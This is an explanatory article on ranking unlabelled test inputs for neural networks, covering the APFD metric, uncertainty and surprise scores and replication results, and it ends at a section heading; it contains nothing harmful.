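# Ranking test inputs for neural networks, and whether it finds rare dangerous failures

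## What ranking test inputs means and how it is scored

Test input prioritization is a way of testing a neural network when there are more test inputs than people have time to check. The tester starts with a large pool of inputs, such as photographs or film reviews, for which nobody has recorded the right answer. A scoring rule estimates how likely the network is to get each input wrong, and people check the inputs with the highest scores first. If the rule works, they find most of the network's errors early and can stop checking when the money runs out.

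Researchers judge these rules mainly by how early errors appear in the ranked list. This measure counts all errors equally, so a rule can score very well by placing hundreds of mild, familiar mistakes near the top, even if an error that could injure someone is at the bottom.

### Networks, labels and the cost of checking

A neural network consists of layers of small computing units called neurons. Each neuron takes in numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, and passes on a single number, its activation. A training procedure, rather than a developer, adjusts the weights until the network gives mostly right answers on a large set of examples.

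A classifier is a network that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, for instance the ten digits. Its last layer produces one raw score per class, $z_1, \dots, z_K$, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}}$$

Softmax converts raw class scores of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. These probabilities, which always sum to one, are the softmax output, and the network predicts the class with the highest probability. Some networks instead predict a quantity, such as a steering angle. This task is called regression and usually involves no softmax output.

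To check a prediction, the tester needs the input's label, meaning the correct answer. Software engineers call any source of correct answers a test oracle, and neural networks rarely come with an automatic one. *Input Prioritization for Testing Neural Networks* (Byun, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) explains that if a program could produce the right answers, nobody would need the network. So people have to supply the labels, which is slow. Labelling ImageNet, a collection of millions of pictures, took more than 49,000 workers in 167 countries about nine years, according to *DeepGini* (Feng, Wan and colleagues, 2019). Several annotators typically check each label, and in fields such as medical diagnosis they must be specialists.

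Inputs cost almost nothing to collect. *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization* (Weiss and Tonella, 2022) points out that a deployed system records them constantly, and with very many users there are soon too many for anyone to review.

Reusing old labels does not solve the problem. Developers usually test a network on labelled data held back from the same source as its training data, but in use the network receives data from elsewhere. This difference is called distribution shift. Hu, Guo and colleagues' survey of 90 papers, *Test Optimization in DNN Testing*, separates synthetic shift, which a computer produces by adding fog to existing pictures or changing their brightness, from natural shift, as when a wildlife classifier receives pictures from camera traps that supplied none of its training data. Shift can greatly reduce accuracy. The weakest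 digit classifier that Byun and colleagues trained was right on 97.7% of held-back images from its own dataset but on 72.9% of images from a second collection of handwritten digits, a drop that could not have been found without labels for the new images.

### From software tests to neural networks

Software engineers were studying which tests to run first by the late 1990s, before deep learning, because large programs accumulate many tests and running them all after every change takes time. Gregg Rothermel and colleagues defined the problem in the form that Feng and colleagues repeat: given a set of tests and a function that assigns a value to every possible ordering of it, find the ordering with the highest value. In practice, most methods ranked tests by code coverage, the share of the program's code that a test runs, on the assumption that covering a lot of code early would also reveal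 faults early.

Ordinary software tests usually come with their expected results, so a good order mostly saves machine time and gives developers faster feedback. With neural networks, labelling the inputs takes far longer than running the network on them. Weiss and Tonella ordered a full test set of handwritten digits in under two seconds with DeepGini, an uncertainty score computed from the softmax output, while labelling the same images by hand would take days. A ranking method can therefore run the network on the entire pool first and use anything the network computes, as long as the method needs no labels for the pool.

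Byun and colleagues based their 2019 paper on this asymmetry. They tried three signals that a tester can compute without labels. They measured confidence from the softmax output, ranking inputs higher when the probabilities were more evenly spread. They measured uncertainty by running the network many times on the same input, switching off a random part of its neurons each time, and checking how much the predictions varied. They measured surprise as the distance between an input's activations and the activations on training data.

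They tested the signals on two systems. One was a set of four digit classifiers, trained on the 60,000 images of the MNIST dataset and then given images from its extension, EMNIST. The other was TaxiNet, a research prototype that uses images of the runway ahead of a taxiing aircraft to predict the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading angle. The TaxiNet images came from a flight simulator because collecting them with a real aircraft would have cost too much. Because TaxiNet predicts numbers rather than classes, the researchers counted an output as wrong when its error exceeded a fixed threshold.

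### Prioritization, selection and the aims of testing

The field's terminology is inconsistent. Hu and colleagues found that the 46 works on finding wrongly predicted inputs used 14 different names for the task.

A failure is one input on which the model's output is wrong or unacceptable. Test input prioritization orders a pool of inputs so that those expected to reveal failures come first. Test selection picks a fixed number of inputs to check, called the labelling budget. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* that any ordering yields a selection if the tester takes the inputs at the top. Some selection methods, however, choose a set without ranking every input. An ordering helps teams that do not know their budget beforehand, because they can stop at any point and will already have checked the inputs ranked most likely to reveal failures.

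People label test inputs for different purposes, and a list that suits one may be useless for another. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*, define three:

- Finding failures: choose the inputs on which the model does worst.
- Estimating accuracy: choose inputs on which the model's accuracy comes as close as possible to its accuracy on the whole pool.
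- Guiding retraining: choose inputs that, once labelled and added to the training data, improve the model most.

Hu and colleagues add a fourth, choosing the best of several candidate models.

The first two aims conflict, because the better a ranking is at finding failures, the less its top inputs represent the pool. Suppose a pool holds ten inputs, two of which fail, and a good ranking puts those two in first and third place. A tester who checks the top three finds both failures, but would be badly wrong to report an error rate of two in three, since the true rate for the pool is one in five. Zhang and colleagues compared 15 methods across 1,640 combinations of model, data and objective, and found that the methods that estimated accuracy best spread their choices over varied inputs. None of the 15 had previously been evaluated on all three aims.

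Weiss and Tonella observe that the useful inputs for retraining are those that the training data represented poorly, whether or not the current model gets them wrong. Results from Byun and colleagues show that finding failures and improving a model through retraining are only loosely connected. They added 600 labelled EMNIST images to the training set, taken either from the top of a ranking or at random. For their most accurate digit classifier, every ranking beat the random batch, with accuracies of 97.95% to 98.44% against 97.48%. For the least accurate one, the random batch (90.6%) beat the confidence and uncertainty rankings, and only the surprise rankings did better. Retraining took too many resources to repeat many times, so differences of a point or less may be chance.

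### The APFD score

Most papers on prioritization score an ordering by its Average Percentage of Faults Detected, or APFD, which they took over from software testing. For a pool of $n$ inputs, of which $m$ fail, let $p_1, \dots, p_m$ be the positions of the failing inputs in the ordering. Then

$$\text{APFD} = 1 - \frac{p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_m}{n\,m} + \frac{1}{2n}$$

In the pool of ten with failures at positions 1 and 3, the positions sum to 4 and $nm$ is 20, so the score is $1 - 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.85$. APFD is the area under the line that plots the share of failures found against the share of inputs checked.

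Even a perfect ordering scores less than 1. The example scores 0.90 with the two failures in first and second place, and 0.10 with both at the very end. In general, the best possible score is $1 - m/(2n)$ and the worst is $m/(2n)$, so the best possible score falls as the model fails on more inputs. If half the pool fails, no ordering can score above 0.75. Random order averages 0.50 regardless of the number of failures.

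Because the highest possible score varies, some researchers rescale it. Feng and colleagues set the worst ordering to 0 and the best to 1. Byun and colleagues divide the area under the curve by the area for a perfect ordering, so a perfect ordering scores 100 but a random one still scores somewhere above 50. A reader who compares figures across papers without checking the formula can easily mistake a change of scale for a better method. For example, Byun and colleagues report 87.9 for ranking by confidence on the weakest digit classifier, which failed on 27% of the test images. The same ordering has a plain APFD of about 0.76 and would score about 0.86 on the scale of Feng and colleagues.

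In Byun and colleagues' study, scores ranged from 87.1 to 94.8 for the digit classifiers and from 74.9 to 86.2 for TaxiNet. All three signals did far better than chance. For any one digit classifier, their scores were mostly within two points of each other, so on these data the choice of signal mattered less than the choice of network. Rankings also worked better on the more accurate classifiers. The scores understate this difference, because random order would score about 51 for the best digit classifier and about 58 for the worst. The researchers suggested distribution shift as a likely cause, because a network that performs badly on the new data may also produce less useful signals about where it fails.

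Selection needs a different score because there is no full ordering to measure. A common one is the share of all failures that the selected inputs contain, but Hu and colleagues warn that it becomes uninformative when the pool holds more failures than the budget allows anyone to check. If 500 inputs fail and the team can label 100, even a flawless selection contains only a fifth of the failures. Li and colleagues instead divide the number of failures found by either the budget or the total number of failures, whichever is smaller, so a flawless selection scores 100%.

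A more basic difficulty is what counts as a fault. In ordinary software, a fault is a defect in the code, and one defect can make many tests fail. The original APFD uses the position of the first test that exposes each defect, so later tests that expose the same defect do not affect the score. Work on neural networks kept the formula but usually changed what it counts. Weiss and Tonella state explicitly that each misclassified input counts as a separate fault. A classifier that misclassifies every 7 with a crossbar will then have as many faults as there are crossed 7s in the pool.

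Here, "failure" means a single wrong output, and "fault" means an underlying cause shared by several failures. Counting faults instead of failures changes the score even in the pool of ten. If both failures have the same cause, there is only one fault, the tester finds it at position 1, and the score is 0.95, the highest possible. Nobody can point to a faulty line in a neural network, so researchers usually estimate faults by clustering similar failed inputs. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) describes this step as an approximation.

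### Easy errors and dangerous ones

A dangerous behaviour is a failure that can cause serious harm once the whole system acts on it. Asking whether a ranking finds dangerous failures or just easy ones mixes four separate properties of a failure, listed below, as if they formed a single scale. Of the four, APFD depends directly only on the third, through the order it scores.

1. How often the failure occurs in use.
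2. How much harm it does.
3. Whether the model's own signals reveal it.
4. Whether it repeats a failure that the testers already know.

How often a type of input appears in a test pool is a poor guide to how often it appears in use, because researchers often decide what goes into the pool. For example, Li and colleagues drew half the inputs in one of their pools from the ordinary test set and half from images or texts that an attack algorithm had altered to cause errors. This is a reasonable way to stress a ranking method, but it doesn't indicate how many such inputs a user would send.

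The harm from a wrong prediction depends on what surrounds the model. Weiss and Tonella distinguish a model failure, which is a wrong prediction, from a system failure, which someone can observe from outside, and note that the rest of the system may compensate for the occasional wrong prediction. For example, a braking system that looks at thirty frames a second can still work if the model misreads one of them. Most scores also ignore the size of an error. Zhang and colleagues partly account for it by counting steering errors at eleven thresholds from 0 to 25 degrees and averaging the counts, so an error of 26 degrees counts at all eleven and an error of 3 degrees at only two. But this average ignores where the car is, and an error of 3 degrees towards a cliff is worse than one of 26 degrees in an empty car park. Software engineers proposed a version of APFD weighted by severity as early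 as 2001, but the standard score for neural networks doesn't take severity into account.

Ranking depends on whether a failure shows up in the model's signals. A score based on uncertainty works well for inputs near the boundary between two classes, where the probabilities are close together. But Li and colleagues argue that it can miss inputs that look unlike the training data and still receive a confident prediction. Byun and colleagues had earlier raised a similar worry about softmax probabilities. Their example is an altered picture that any person would recognise as an ostrich but that a classifier can label a panda with 99% confidence. A ranking that puts the least confident predictions first would place that picture near the end.

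Because many failures can come from the same fault, two test sets with the same number of failures can expose very different numbers of faults. A tester who has already labelled fifty crossed sevens, for example, learns very little from the next fifty. Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and Briand (2026), in *CAFD*, call comparisons by failure counts "highly misleading" for this reason, and *DeepGD* (2023) makes the same objection to comparing selection methods by their misprediction rates.

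These properties can combine in any way, and an example based on TaxiNet shows how this affects the score. Byun and colleagues found that the top-ranked images included views of runway intersections, where the centre line disappears and the network's uncertainty is high. Suppose a pool of 10,000 images contains 200 intersections on which the output is slightly past the error threshold. Aircraft cross intersections on every trip, the steering corrects itself a moment later, and the developers have known about the problem for months. The pool also contains one image in which low sun on wet concrete makes a seam look like the centre line. For this image, the network gives a steady prediction with no sign of uncertainty that would take the aircraft off the pavement. This happens once in several thousand trips, and nobody has seen it before.

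A ranking by uncertainty might put the 200 intersections in the first 200 places and the seam in the last. Its APFD is 0.985, against a maximum of 0.990 for this pool, and most papers would report that as near-perfect. If the intersections count as one fault and the seam as another, the tester discovers the two faults at positions 1 and 10,000, and the score falls to 0.50. Random order would average about 0.75 on this count, because an intersection would normally turn up within the first fifty or so images and the seam would come, on average, halfway down. Neither way of counting takes harm into account, so both scores would be the same if the seam were harmless and aircraft left the pavement at the intersections.

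## Uncertainty: ranking by the model's own doubt

In the runway example, the intersections came first because the network's predictions for them were uncertain. Uncertainty is the signal that requires the least computation for ranking test inputs, since a tester can usually calculate it from the softmax output alone. Ranking by uncertainty works only if wrong predictions tend to be uncertain.

According to *Test Selection for Deep Learning Systems* (Ma, Papadakis and colleagues, 2019), misclassifications happen where classes lie close together or overlap, as when a hastily written 4 looks like a 9. The training set contains many such digits, some labelled 4 and some labelled 9, and training usually penalises a network heavily for assigning high probability to the wrong class. Across these digits, the penalty is smallest when the network divides its probability between 4 and 9, so the softmax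 output usually shows when a digit is ambiguous.

The premise is therefore reasonable when the test inputs resemble the training data and the errors are close calls. It fails for confident errors, and it is weaker for unfamiliar inputs, because nothing in training has tied the model's probabilities there to the right answers. DAT, one of the 15 selection methods that Zhang and colleagues compared, allows for unfamiliar inputs by picking from them at random and using DeepGini to choose among the familiar ones.

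### Four scores from the softmax output

DeepGini is one minus the sum of the squared class probabilities:

$$\text{DeepGini} = 1 - \sum_{j=1}^{K} p_j^2$$

Feng and colleagues explain the formula with a bag of shapes, from which someone draws a shape, puts it back and draws again. If half the shapes are triangles and half are circles, the two draws match with probability $0.5^2 + 0.5^2 = 0.5$. If 90% are circles and 10% are triangles, they match with probability 0.82. DeepGini is the chance that the draws differ, so it is 0.5 for the first bag and 0.18 for the second. It reaches its maximum, $1 - 1/K$, when all $K$ classes have the same probability.

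Entropy, which comes from information theory, has the same maximum point but uses logarithms:

$$\text{Entropy} = -\sum_{j=1}^{K} p_j \ln p_j$$

The other two scores use only the highest one or two softmax probabilities. The first is one minus the highest probability, $1 - p_{(1)}$, which researchers call MaxP or Vanilla Softmax. The second subtracts the margin between the top two classes, $p_{(1)} - p_{(2)}$, from one, so a smaller margin gives a higher uncertainty score.

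These scores can disagree. Take input A, with probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0), and input B, with probabilities (0.6, 0.2, 0.2):

| Score | Input A | Input B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGini | 0.50 | 0.56 | B |
| Entropy | 0.69 | 0.95 | B |
| One minus the highest probability | 0.50 | 0.40 | A |
| One minus the margin | 1.00 | 0.60 | A |

DeepGini and entropy are higher for B because its probability spreads over all three classes. The scores based on the highest probability and the margin are higher for A because its top two classes are tied. These two scores can also rank inputs differently. For the outputs (0.5, 0.45, 0.05) and (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), the margin ranks the first input higher, and the highest probability ranks the second higher.

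If the probabilities were exactly right, one minus the highest probability would be the true chance of failure. The network would be wrong on A half the time and on B 40% of the time, so A should come first. Ranking by this score would, on average, find at least as many failures as any other ordering for the same number of labelled inputs. DeepGini would be the chance of failure for a classifier that picks a class at random in proportion to its probabilities instead of always taking the top one. DeepGini can therefore find more failures on average than the simpler score only when the probabilities are inaccurate.

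With two classes, all four scores give the same order. Let $q$ be the higher probability and $1 - q$ the other. Then DeepGini equals $2q(1-q)$, one minus the highest probability is $1 - q$, one minus the margin is $2(1-q)$, and entropy is $-q \ln q - (1-q)\ln(1-q)$. All four fall as $q$ rises from 0.5 to 1, so each ranks the inputs from lowest $q$ to highest.

The orderings should often nearly agree with more classes too. Li and colleagues assume that accurate modern networks usually concentrate their probability on two classes. When that is true, the remaining classes contribute little to any of the scores.

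### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random subset of a network's neurons at each step to keep the network from relying on only a few of them. Monte Carlo dropout, which Byun and colleagues used as their uncertainty signal, keeps dropout on during testing and measures how much the predictions for the same input vary from run to run.

According to Ma and colleagues, the softmax output indicates how far an input is from the boundaries between classes, while the variation between runs indicates how sure one can be about where those boundaries are.

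Researchers have turned the runs into a score in several ways. Weiss and Tonella used 200 runs and the variation ratio, which is the share of runs that disagree with the most common prediction. If 150 of the 200 runs predict a 4, the score is 0.25. Ma and colleagues used 50 runs. One of their scores was the variance of each class probability across the runs, averaged over the classes. For another, they counted how many runs predicted each class and compared the counts with an even split.

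A score based on counting predictions leaves many easy inputs tied, because all the runs agree on them, and the order among tied inputs is arbitrary. Ma and colleagues tried breaking ties by the highest probability, which helped when they used the ranking to choose retraining data for a clothing classifier.

### The first studies

Feng and colleagues tested DeepGini on eight networks and four image datasets. On MNIST, with a network of only 258 neurons, it scored 0.984 on their rescaled version of APFD, where a perfect ordering scores 1. The rival methods used coverage or surprise, and the best of them scored 0.658. DeepGini ranked the 10,000 test images in 0.45 seconds.

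All of the rival methods used the network's internal activations. Feng and colleagues described entropy as almost equivalent to DeepGini, but preferred DeepGini because it was easier to compute and justify. They did not compare the two experimentally. Their results were strong evidence that uncertainty is a useful signal, but not that DeepGini is preferable to other measures of it.

Ma and colleagues did compare several measures. They trained one classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and another on Fashion-MNIST, a set of grey images of clothing. Both were right on more than 92% of held-back images. For each image they recorded whether the prediction was right and computed the correlation with each score. For the highest probability and three dropout scores, the Pearson correlations were between 0.43 and 0.49 in size. For the surprise scores they were below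 0.1. (Adding images that an attack algorithm had altered to cause errors raised the correlation for the highest probability to as much as 0.88.)

A correlation of 0.45 is useful for ranking, but it leaves about four-fifths of the variation unexplained. Ma and colleagues acknowledged that their scores could not cleanly separate right predictions from wrong ones. They also noted that earlier work overlooked the model's highest output probability, although it was among the most effective scores and needed no extra runs of the model.

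For retraining, they started with 10,000 random training images and repeatedly added the 5,000 most uncertain of the remaining ones. On Fashion-MNIST, accuracy rose by about 2.7 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for random selection. They reported this as up to 80% more gain, which makes the improvement sound more dramatic than it is.

### The 2022 replication

Weiss and Tonella checked the DeepGini results and added the missing comparison. They tested 39 rankers: DeepGini, four other uncertainty scores, 24 variants of coverage and ten of surprise. They wrote their code without looking at the original, to avoid copying any bugs.

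They used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and IMDB, a collection of film reviews that a network must classify as positive or negative. For each dataset they trained 100 networks, because randomness in training can change how well a ranker does. They tested each network on an ordinary test set and on a second one that also contained corrupted inputs, such as blurred pictures or reviews with typing errors. Feng and colleagues had used adversarial images instead of corrupted inputs, but networks tend to misclassify adversarial images by only a narrow margin, which favours uncertainty scores.

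These are the average APFD scores, in percent, for the five uncertainty rankers. The first figure in each cell is for the ordinary test set, and the second is for the test set with corrupted inputs.

| Ranker | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGini | 98.22 / 87.80 | 86.35 / 72.36 | 70.89 / 68.90 | 73.52 / 68.93 |
| One minus the highest probability | 98.22 / 88.09 | 86.42 / 72.26 | 70.81 / 68.79 | 73.52 / 68.93 |
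| One minus the margin | 98.21 / 88.61 | 86.28 / 71.80 | 70.55 / 68.47 | 73.52 / 68.93 |
| Entropy | 98.20 / 87.27 | 86.03 / 72.47 | 70.97 / 69.03 | 73.52 / 68.93 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 97.35 / 90.59 | 83.71 / 73.07 | n/a | 60.38 / 56.56 |

DeepGini beat the coverage and surprise rankers, as Feng and colleagues had reported, but it did no better than the simplest alternative, one minus the highest probability. Weiss and Tonella compared every pair of rankers, correcting for the 741 comparisons, and found no significant difference between these two. The four softmax scores are within 1.4 points of one another in every column, and identical on IMDB, which has only two classes.

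Monte Carlo dropout scored best on the corrupted versions of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. On film reviews it was more than 12 points worse than the others. It also took between 221 and 392 seconds per test set, while the softmax scores took at most three.

DeepGini's APFD drop from 98.2 on MNIST to 70.9 on CIFAR-10 overstates how much worse it did, because the highest possible APFD falls as a network makes more errors. The CIFAR-10 networks classified only about 69% of inputs correctly, so even a perfect ordering would have scored about 85. On the rescaled version of APFD, DeepGini's results on the ordinary test sets come to roughly 0.99 for MNIST, 0.90 for Fashion-MNIST, 0.80 for CIFAR-10 and 0.78 for IMDB.

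Each rescaled figure is the chance that a randomly chosen failing input ranks above a randomly chosen one the model gets right. On CIFAR-10, DeepGini puts such a pair in the wrong order about one time in five. With corrupted inputs in the pool, the same calculation gives about 0.90, 0.81, 0.79 and 0.74 for the four datasets. Uncertainty became less reliable on all four, though the drop on CIFAR-10 was slight.

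The choice of score made little difference to retraining either. On the test sets with corrupted inputs, retraining on inputs selected with DeepGini gave accuracies 0.4 to 1.3 points higher than retraining on randomly selected inputs, and the simpler scores gave similar gains. Weiss and Tonella concluded that anyone proposing a new ranking method should compare it with even the most naive baselines.

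Later researchers have not settled on one best score. *MetaSel* (2025), a paper on selecting tests for fine-tuned networks, describes the findings on DeepGini and the margin as mixed, and uses both as baselines along with the highest probability. In 2026, Li and colleagues ranked more than 20 methods by APFD on ordinary, corrupted and adversarial versions of six datasets, 18 settings in all. The margin and entropy each had an average rank of 5.8, DeepGini 6.3 and the highest probability 6.7.

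### Calibration

The simplest score would be the best one if the probabilities were accurate, so it is natural to try to correct them. A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. Of all the predictions to which it assigns 80%, for example, 80% should be correct. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error. To compute it, researchers group predictions into bins by their highest probability, and compare the average probability in each bin with the share of predictions that were right:

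$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of predictions in bin $b$, and $n$ is the total. Weiss and Tonella warn that networks tend to be overconfident, meaning that one minus the highest probability typically underestimates the chance of a failure.

A badly calibrated network can still rank well. Suppose a network assigns 99% to a group of predictions of which 90% are right, and 90% to a group of which 60% are right. It is overconfident about both groups, but the ranking correctly puts the second group first. Conversely, a network that is right on 90% of the pool and assigns exactly 90% to every prediction is perfectly calibrated but useless for ranking.

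A correction therefore improves APFD only if it moves some inputs past others. A common correction is temperature scaling, which divides the raw class scores by the same constant before the softmax. This never changes the order with two classes, but it can with three or more. For example, dividing by two turns B's probabilities from (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) into about (0.46, 0.27, 0.27) and leaves A's at (0.5, 0.5, 0), so the highest-probability score ranks B first instead of A. Such swaps don't necessarily bring failures forward, because the constant is the same for right and wrong predictions.

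### Repairing individual probabilities

To improve a ranking, a correction has to lower the network's confidence more on wrong predictions than on right ones. *In Defense of Simple Techniques for Neural Network Test Case Selection* (2023) proposes correcting an input's probabilities using its neighbours, other test inputs that resemble it. The version that later researchers tested averages the input's own probabilities with the mean probabilities of its ten nearest neighbours. If the network assigns 95% to its prediction, but the neighbours average 55% for that class, the new figure is 75%. The method needs no labels, but finding the neighbours takes time.

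Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *FAST*, look for the source of the overconfidence inside the network. A feature, in their terms, is the output of one neuron, or of one filter in an image network. They found that some features add almost nothing to the network's confidence when it is confidently right, but can add a lot when it is confidently wrong. FAST removes those features and recalculates the probabilities:

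1. For each class, collect training examples that the network classifies correctly with a probability above 0.9.
2. Set one feature in a late layer to zero, measure how far the average probability of the correct class falls, and repeat for every feature in the layer.
3. Mark the features with the smallest effect, typically about 5% of the layer, as noise for that class.
4. For each test input, note the predicted class, set that class's noisy features to zero, and run the remaining layers again.
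5. Compute DeepGini, or another uncertainty score, from the new probabilities.

FAST changes only the input's place in the ranking, not the network's prediction. It switches off deliberately chosen features and needs only a partial second run, whereas Monte Carlo dropout switches off features at random and needs many runs.

Chen and colleagues tested FAST on eight image classifiers. On ordinary data its average APFD was 85.4, against 83.0 for DeepGini, 83.9 for the neighbour method and 82.3 for Monte Carlo dropout. On corrupted data it scored 73.6, against 71.2 for DeepGini. The gains on film reviews and spoken commands were under one point. FAST took about two minutes per 10,000 inputs, most of it spent measuring the features, which a tester does only once per network.

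The average gain was two and a half points, but FAST made more difference near the top of the list. At small labelling budgets, it found 10% to 18% more failures than the plain uncertainty scores, depending on the dataset. Removing too many features made the ranking worse, as did removing them from an early layer in some cases.

FAST mostly failed to improve on DeepGini in the 2026 comparison. Its APFD was higher in only four of the 18 settings, and its average rank of 8.3 was behind all four plain softmax scores. The test was probably not hostile or careless, since FAST's first author, Jialuo Chen, also co-wrote the later paper. The largest losses were on a vision transformer, a type of network the original study did not include. On ordinary images, FAST scored 80.6 with this network and DeepGini scored 86.9. Li and colleagues took their settings from earlier studies, and settings that suit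 one type of network may not suit another.

Li and colleagues were surprised that most other recent rankers had no consistent advantage over the classical scores, even though many need more information and computing time. The exception was their own method, DuFP, which combines doubt between classes with a measure of how untypical an input is of its predicted class. It came first in 14 of the 18 settings and beat DeepGini by between half a point and five points on ordinary data. Simple scores are therefore no longer the best available, but they remain hard to beat by much on data like the training set.

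### Tests on language models

A language model that chooses from a fixed list of labels is still a classifier, so the same formulas apply. *Fault Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) tested existing methods on four language models, including GPT-4, and four tasks involving text or code. Simple methods such as the margin did well but left much room for improvement.

Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella (2026), in *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks*, ran a larger test with 17 fine-tuned models that classify computer code. The models had to detect duplicate code, security vulnerabilities, or code that its own programmers had marked as needing improvement. They combined seven scores with 12 ways of using them to choose inputs, compared the results with random sampling, and repeated each experiment 30 times. Uncertainty scores were effective at finding failures early, as they had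 been for images, but the results varied substantially between tasks and models.

Several of these selection methods draw inputs at random, with probability proportional to the score, so the size of the score matters as well as the order. The choice of score can therefore affect the outcome even with two classes. For example, one input's top class might have a probability of 0.9 and another's 0.5. If the score is one minus the highest probability, the first input is a fifth as likely to be drawn as the second. With DeepGini, it is more than a third as likely.

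Some of the tasks also allowed several labels to be right at once, which can make the formulas misleading. If a model assigns 95% to each of two labels, its margin is zero, which counts as the greatest possible doubt even though the model may be sure that both labels apply. The models in the study were small by current standards (the largest one named had about seven billion parameters), so the results may not carry over to the largest models.

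Asgari and colleagues left out tasks in which the model writes text, because the scores do not transfer directly. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and has a separate probability distribution for each one. Perplexity combines the probabilities of the tokens the model produced into one score, which is high when those probabilities were low. But it mixes uncertainty about the facts with uncertainty about the wording. Asked for the capital of France, a model may put nearly all its probability on answers that name Paris and still divide it between "Paris" and "It is Paris". Semantic entropy is meant to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. The tester samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and computes the entropy over the groups.

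*The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) evaluates measures like these for both ranking and calibration. Its ranking score, AUROC, is the chance that a measure puts a random right answer and a random wrong one in the correct order. This is equivalent to APFD on the scale from 0 to 1, so the results can be compared with DeepGini's 0.78 to 0.99 above. On one dataset, perplexity scored 0.71 and semantic entropy 0.70. Both were badly calibrated, with errors of 74 and 66 percentage points, but ranked answers better than chance. On another dataset, semantic entropy scored 0.46, which is within the margin of error of chance.

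All of these measures require the model to write at least one answer first. *Clotho* (2025) instead ranks inputs before the model answers, by comparing its internal activations with those for a small set of labelled examples. In tests on eight tasks and three open-weight models, this complemented the measures that need an answer.

*Last Step Matters* (2026) argues that when a language model works as an agent, carrying out a long series of actions, its uncertainty early in the task cannot predict whether it will fail. If so, testers would have to run each task to the end, or close to it, before ranking it by uncertainty. That would remove much of the speed advantage that ranking has with image classifiers.

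## Surprise: ranking by distance from the training data

Uncertainty scores rank a confident error near the bottom because they use only the network's output. Surprise scores instead compare the activations a test input produces inside the network with those the training inputs produced, and rank the input higher the more the two differ. This assumes that a network is more likely to go wrong on inputs unlike those it learned from.

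In software testing, an adequacy criterion is a standard for deciding whether a set of tests is good enough. Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018) introduced one based on surprise in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*. They wanted test sets to include surprising inputs, but not only the most surprising ones. A picture of a traffic sign would be very surprising to a classifier of animal photographs, but testing on it would reveal little about how well the classifier recognises animals.

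### Three ways to measure surprise

An activation trace is the list of activations that an input produces in a chosen set of neurons, usually one layer. A layer of 100 neurons gives 100 numbers, which can be treated as a point in 100-dimensional space. To measure surprise, the tester runs the training inputs through the trained network, stores their traces, and measures how far each test input's trace is from them. For classifiers, the tester usually compares the test input with training inputs of the predicted class, because an image can be unusual for a 7 without being unusual for a digit.

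Likelihood-based surprise adequacy (LSA) measures how thinly the training traces are spread around the new one. It uses kernel density estimation, which puts a small bell curve on each training trace and averages the heights of all the curves at the new point:

$$\hat f(x) = \frac{1}{|T_c|}\sum_{t \in T_c} K_H\bigl(\alpha(x) - \alpha(t)\bigr), \qquad \text{LSA}(x) = -\ln \hat f(x)$$

Here $\alpha(x)$ is the trace of input $x$, $T_c$ is the set of training inputs that the network assigns to the predicted class, and $K_H$ is a bell curve whose width depends on $H$. Suppose the trace is the activation of a single neuron, $T_c$ contains three inputs with activations of 1, 2 and 3, and the bell curve has a standard deviation of 1. A test input with an activation of 2 has a density of 0.29 and an LSA of 1.2. One with an activation of 6 has a density of 0.0015 and an LSA of 6.5.

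Distance-based surprise adequacy (DSA) needs only two distances:

1. Among the training inputs that the network assigns to the predicted class, find the trace nearest to the test input's trace. The distance between them is $a$.
2. Starting from that training trace, find the nearest training trace of any other class. The distance between these two training traces is $b$.
3. Divide the distances: $\text{DSA} = a/b$.

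For example, a test input that the network classifies as a 7 might have the trace (4, 5) in a layer of two neurons. The nearest training 7 has the trace (1, 1), so $a = \sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$. Among training inputs of other digits, the trace nearest to (1, 1) is (11, 1), so $b = 10$ and DSA is $a/b = 0.5$. A second test input, also classified as a 7, is 3 units from its nearest training 7, but that 7 is only 4 units from a training 1, so the input's DSA is 0.75. The second input ranks higher even though it is closer to its nearest training 7.

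DSA therefore rises both when an input is unusual and when two classes lie close together. Kim and colleagues intended this, because they considered inputs near a class boundary to be valuable tests. But $b$ is measured from the training trace rather than from the test input, so the score doesn't depend on which side of that trace the input lies. An input 3 units from that training 7 on the side facing the 1s gets the same score as one 3 units away on the far side, as long as that 7 is the nearest to both. DSA also requires classes, so it doesn't suit a network that predicts a steering angle. LSA can be used for such a network if the tester compares each input with the whole training set.

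Kim, Feldt and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing DNN Labelling Cost using Surprise Adequacy*, needed a cheaper score for a study of road images at Hyundai. They replaced the stored traces with a summary of each class: the mean trace $\mu_c$ and the covariance matrix $S_c$, which records how much the activations vary and which ones vary together. Surprise is then the Mahalanobis distance from the mean:

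$$\text{MDSA}(x) = \sqrt{(\alpha(x) - \mu_c)^{T}\, S_c^{-1}\, (\alpha(x) - \mu_c)}$$

With a single neuron, this is the number of standard deviations between the activation and the class average. With two unrelated neurons whose standard deviations are 1 and 5, a trace that is 3 above average on the first scores 3, while a trace that is 5 above average on the second scores 1.

The summary works best when a class forms a single cloud of points. If half the training 7s have a crossbar and half do not, the mean may fall in a gap between two clouds, and an input that lands there will score close to zero even though it resembles no training 7. In the replication by Weiss and Tonella, splitting each class into clusters first made the ranking of failures worse on all eight test sets, although it ought to help.

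### Choosing a layer and paying for the distances

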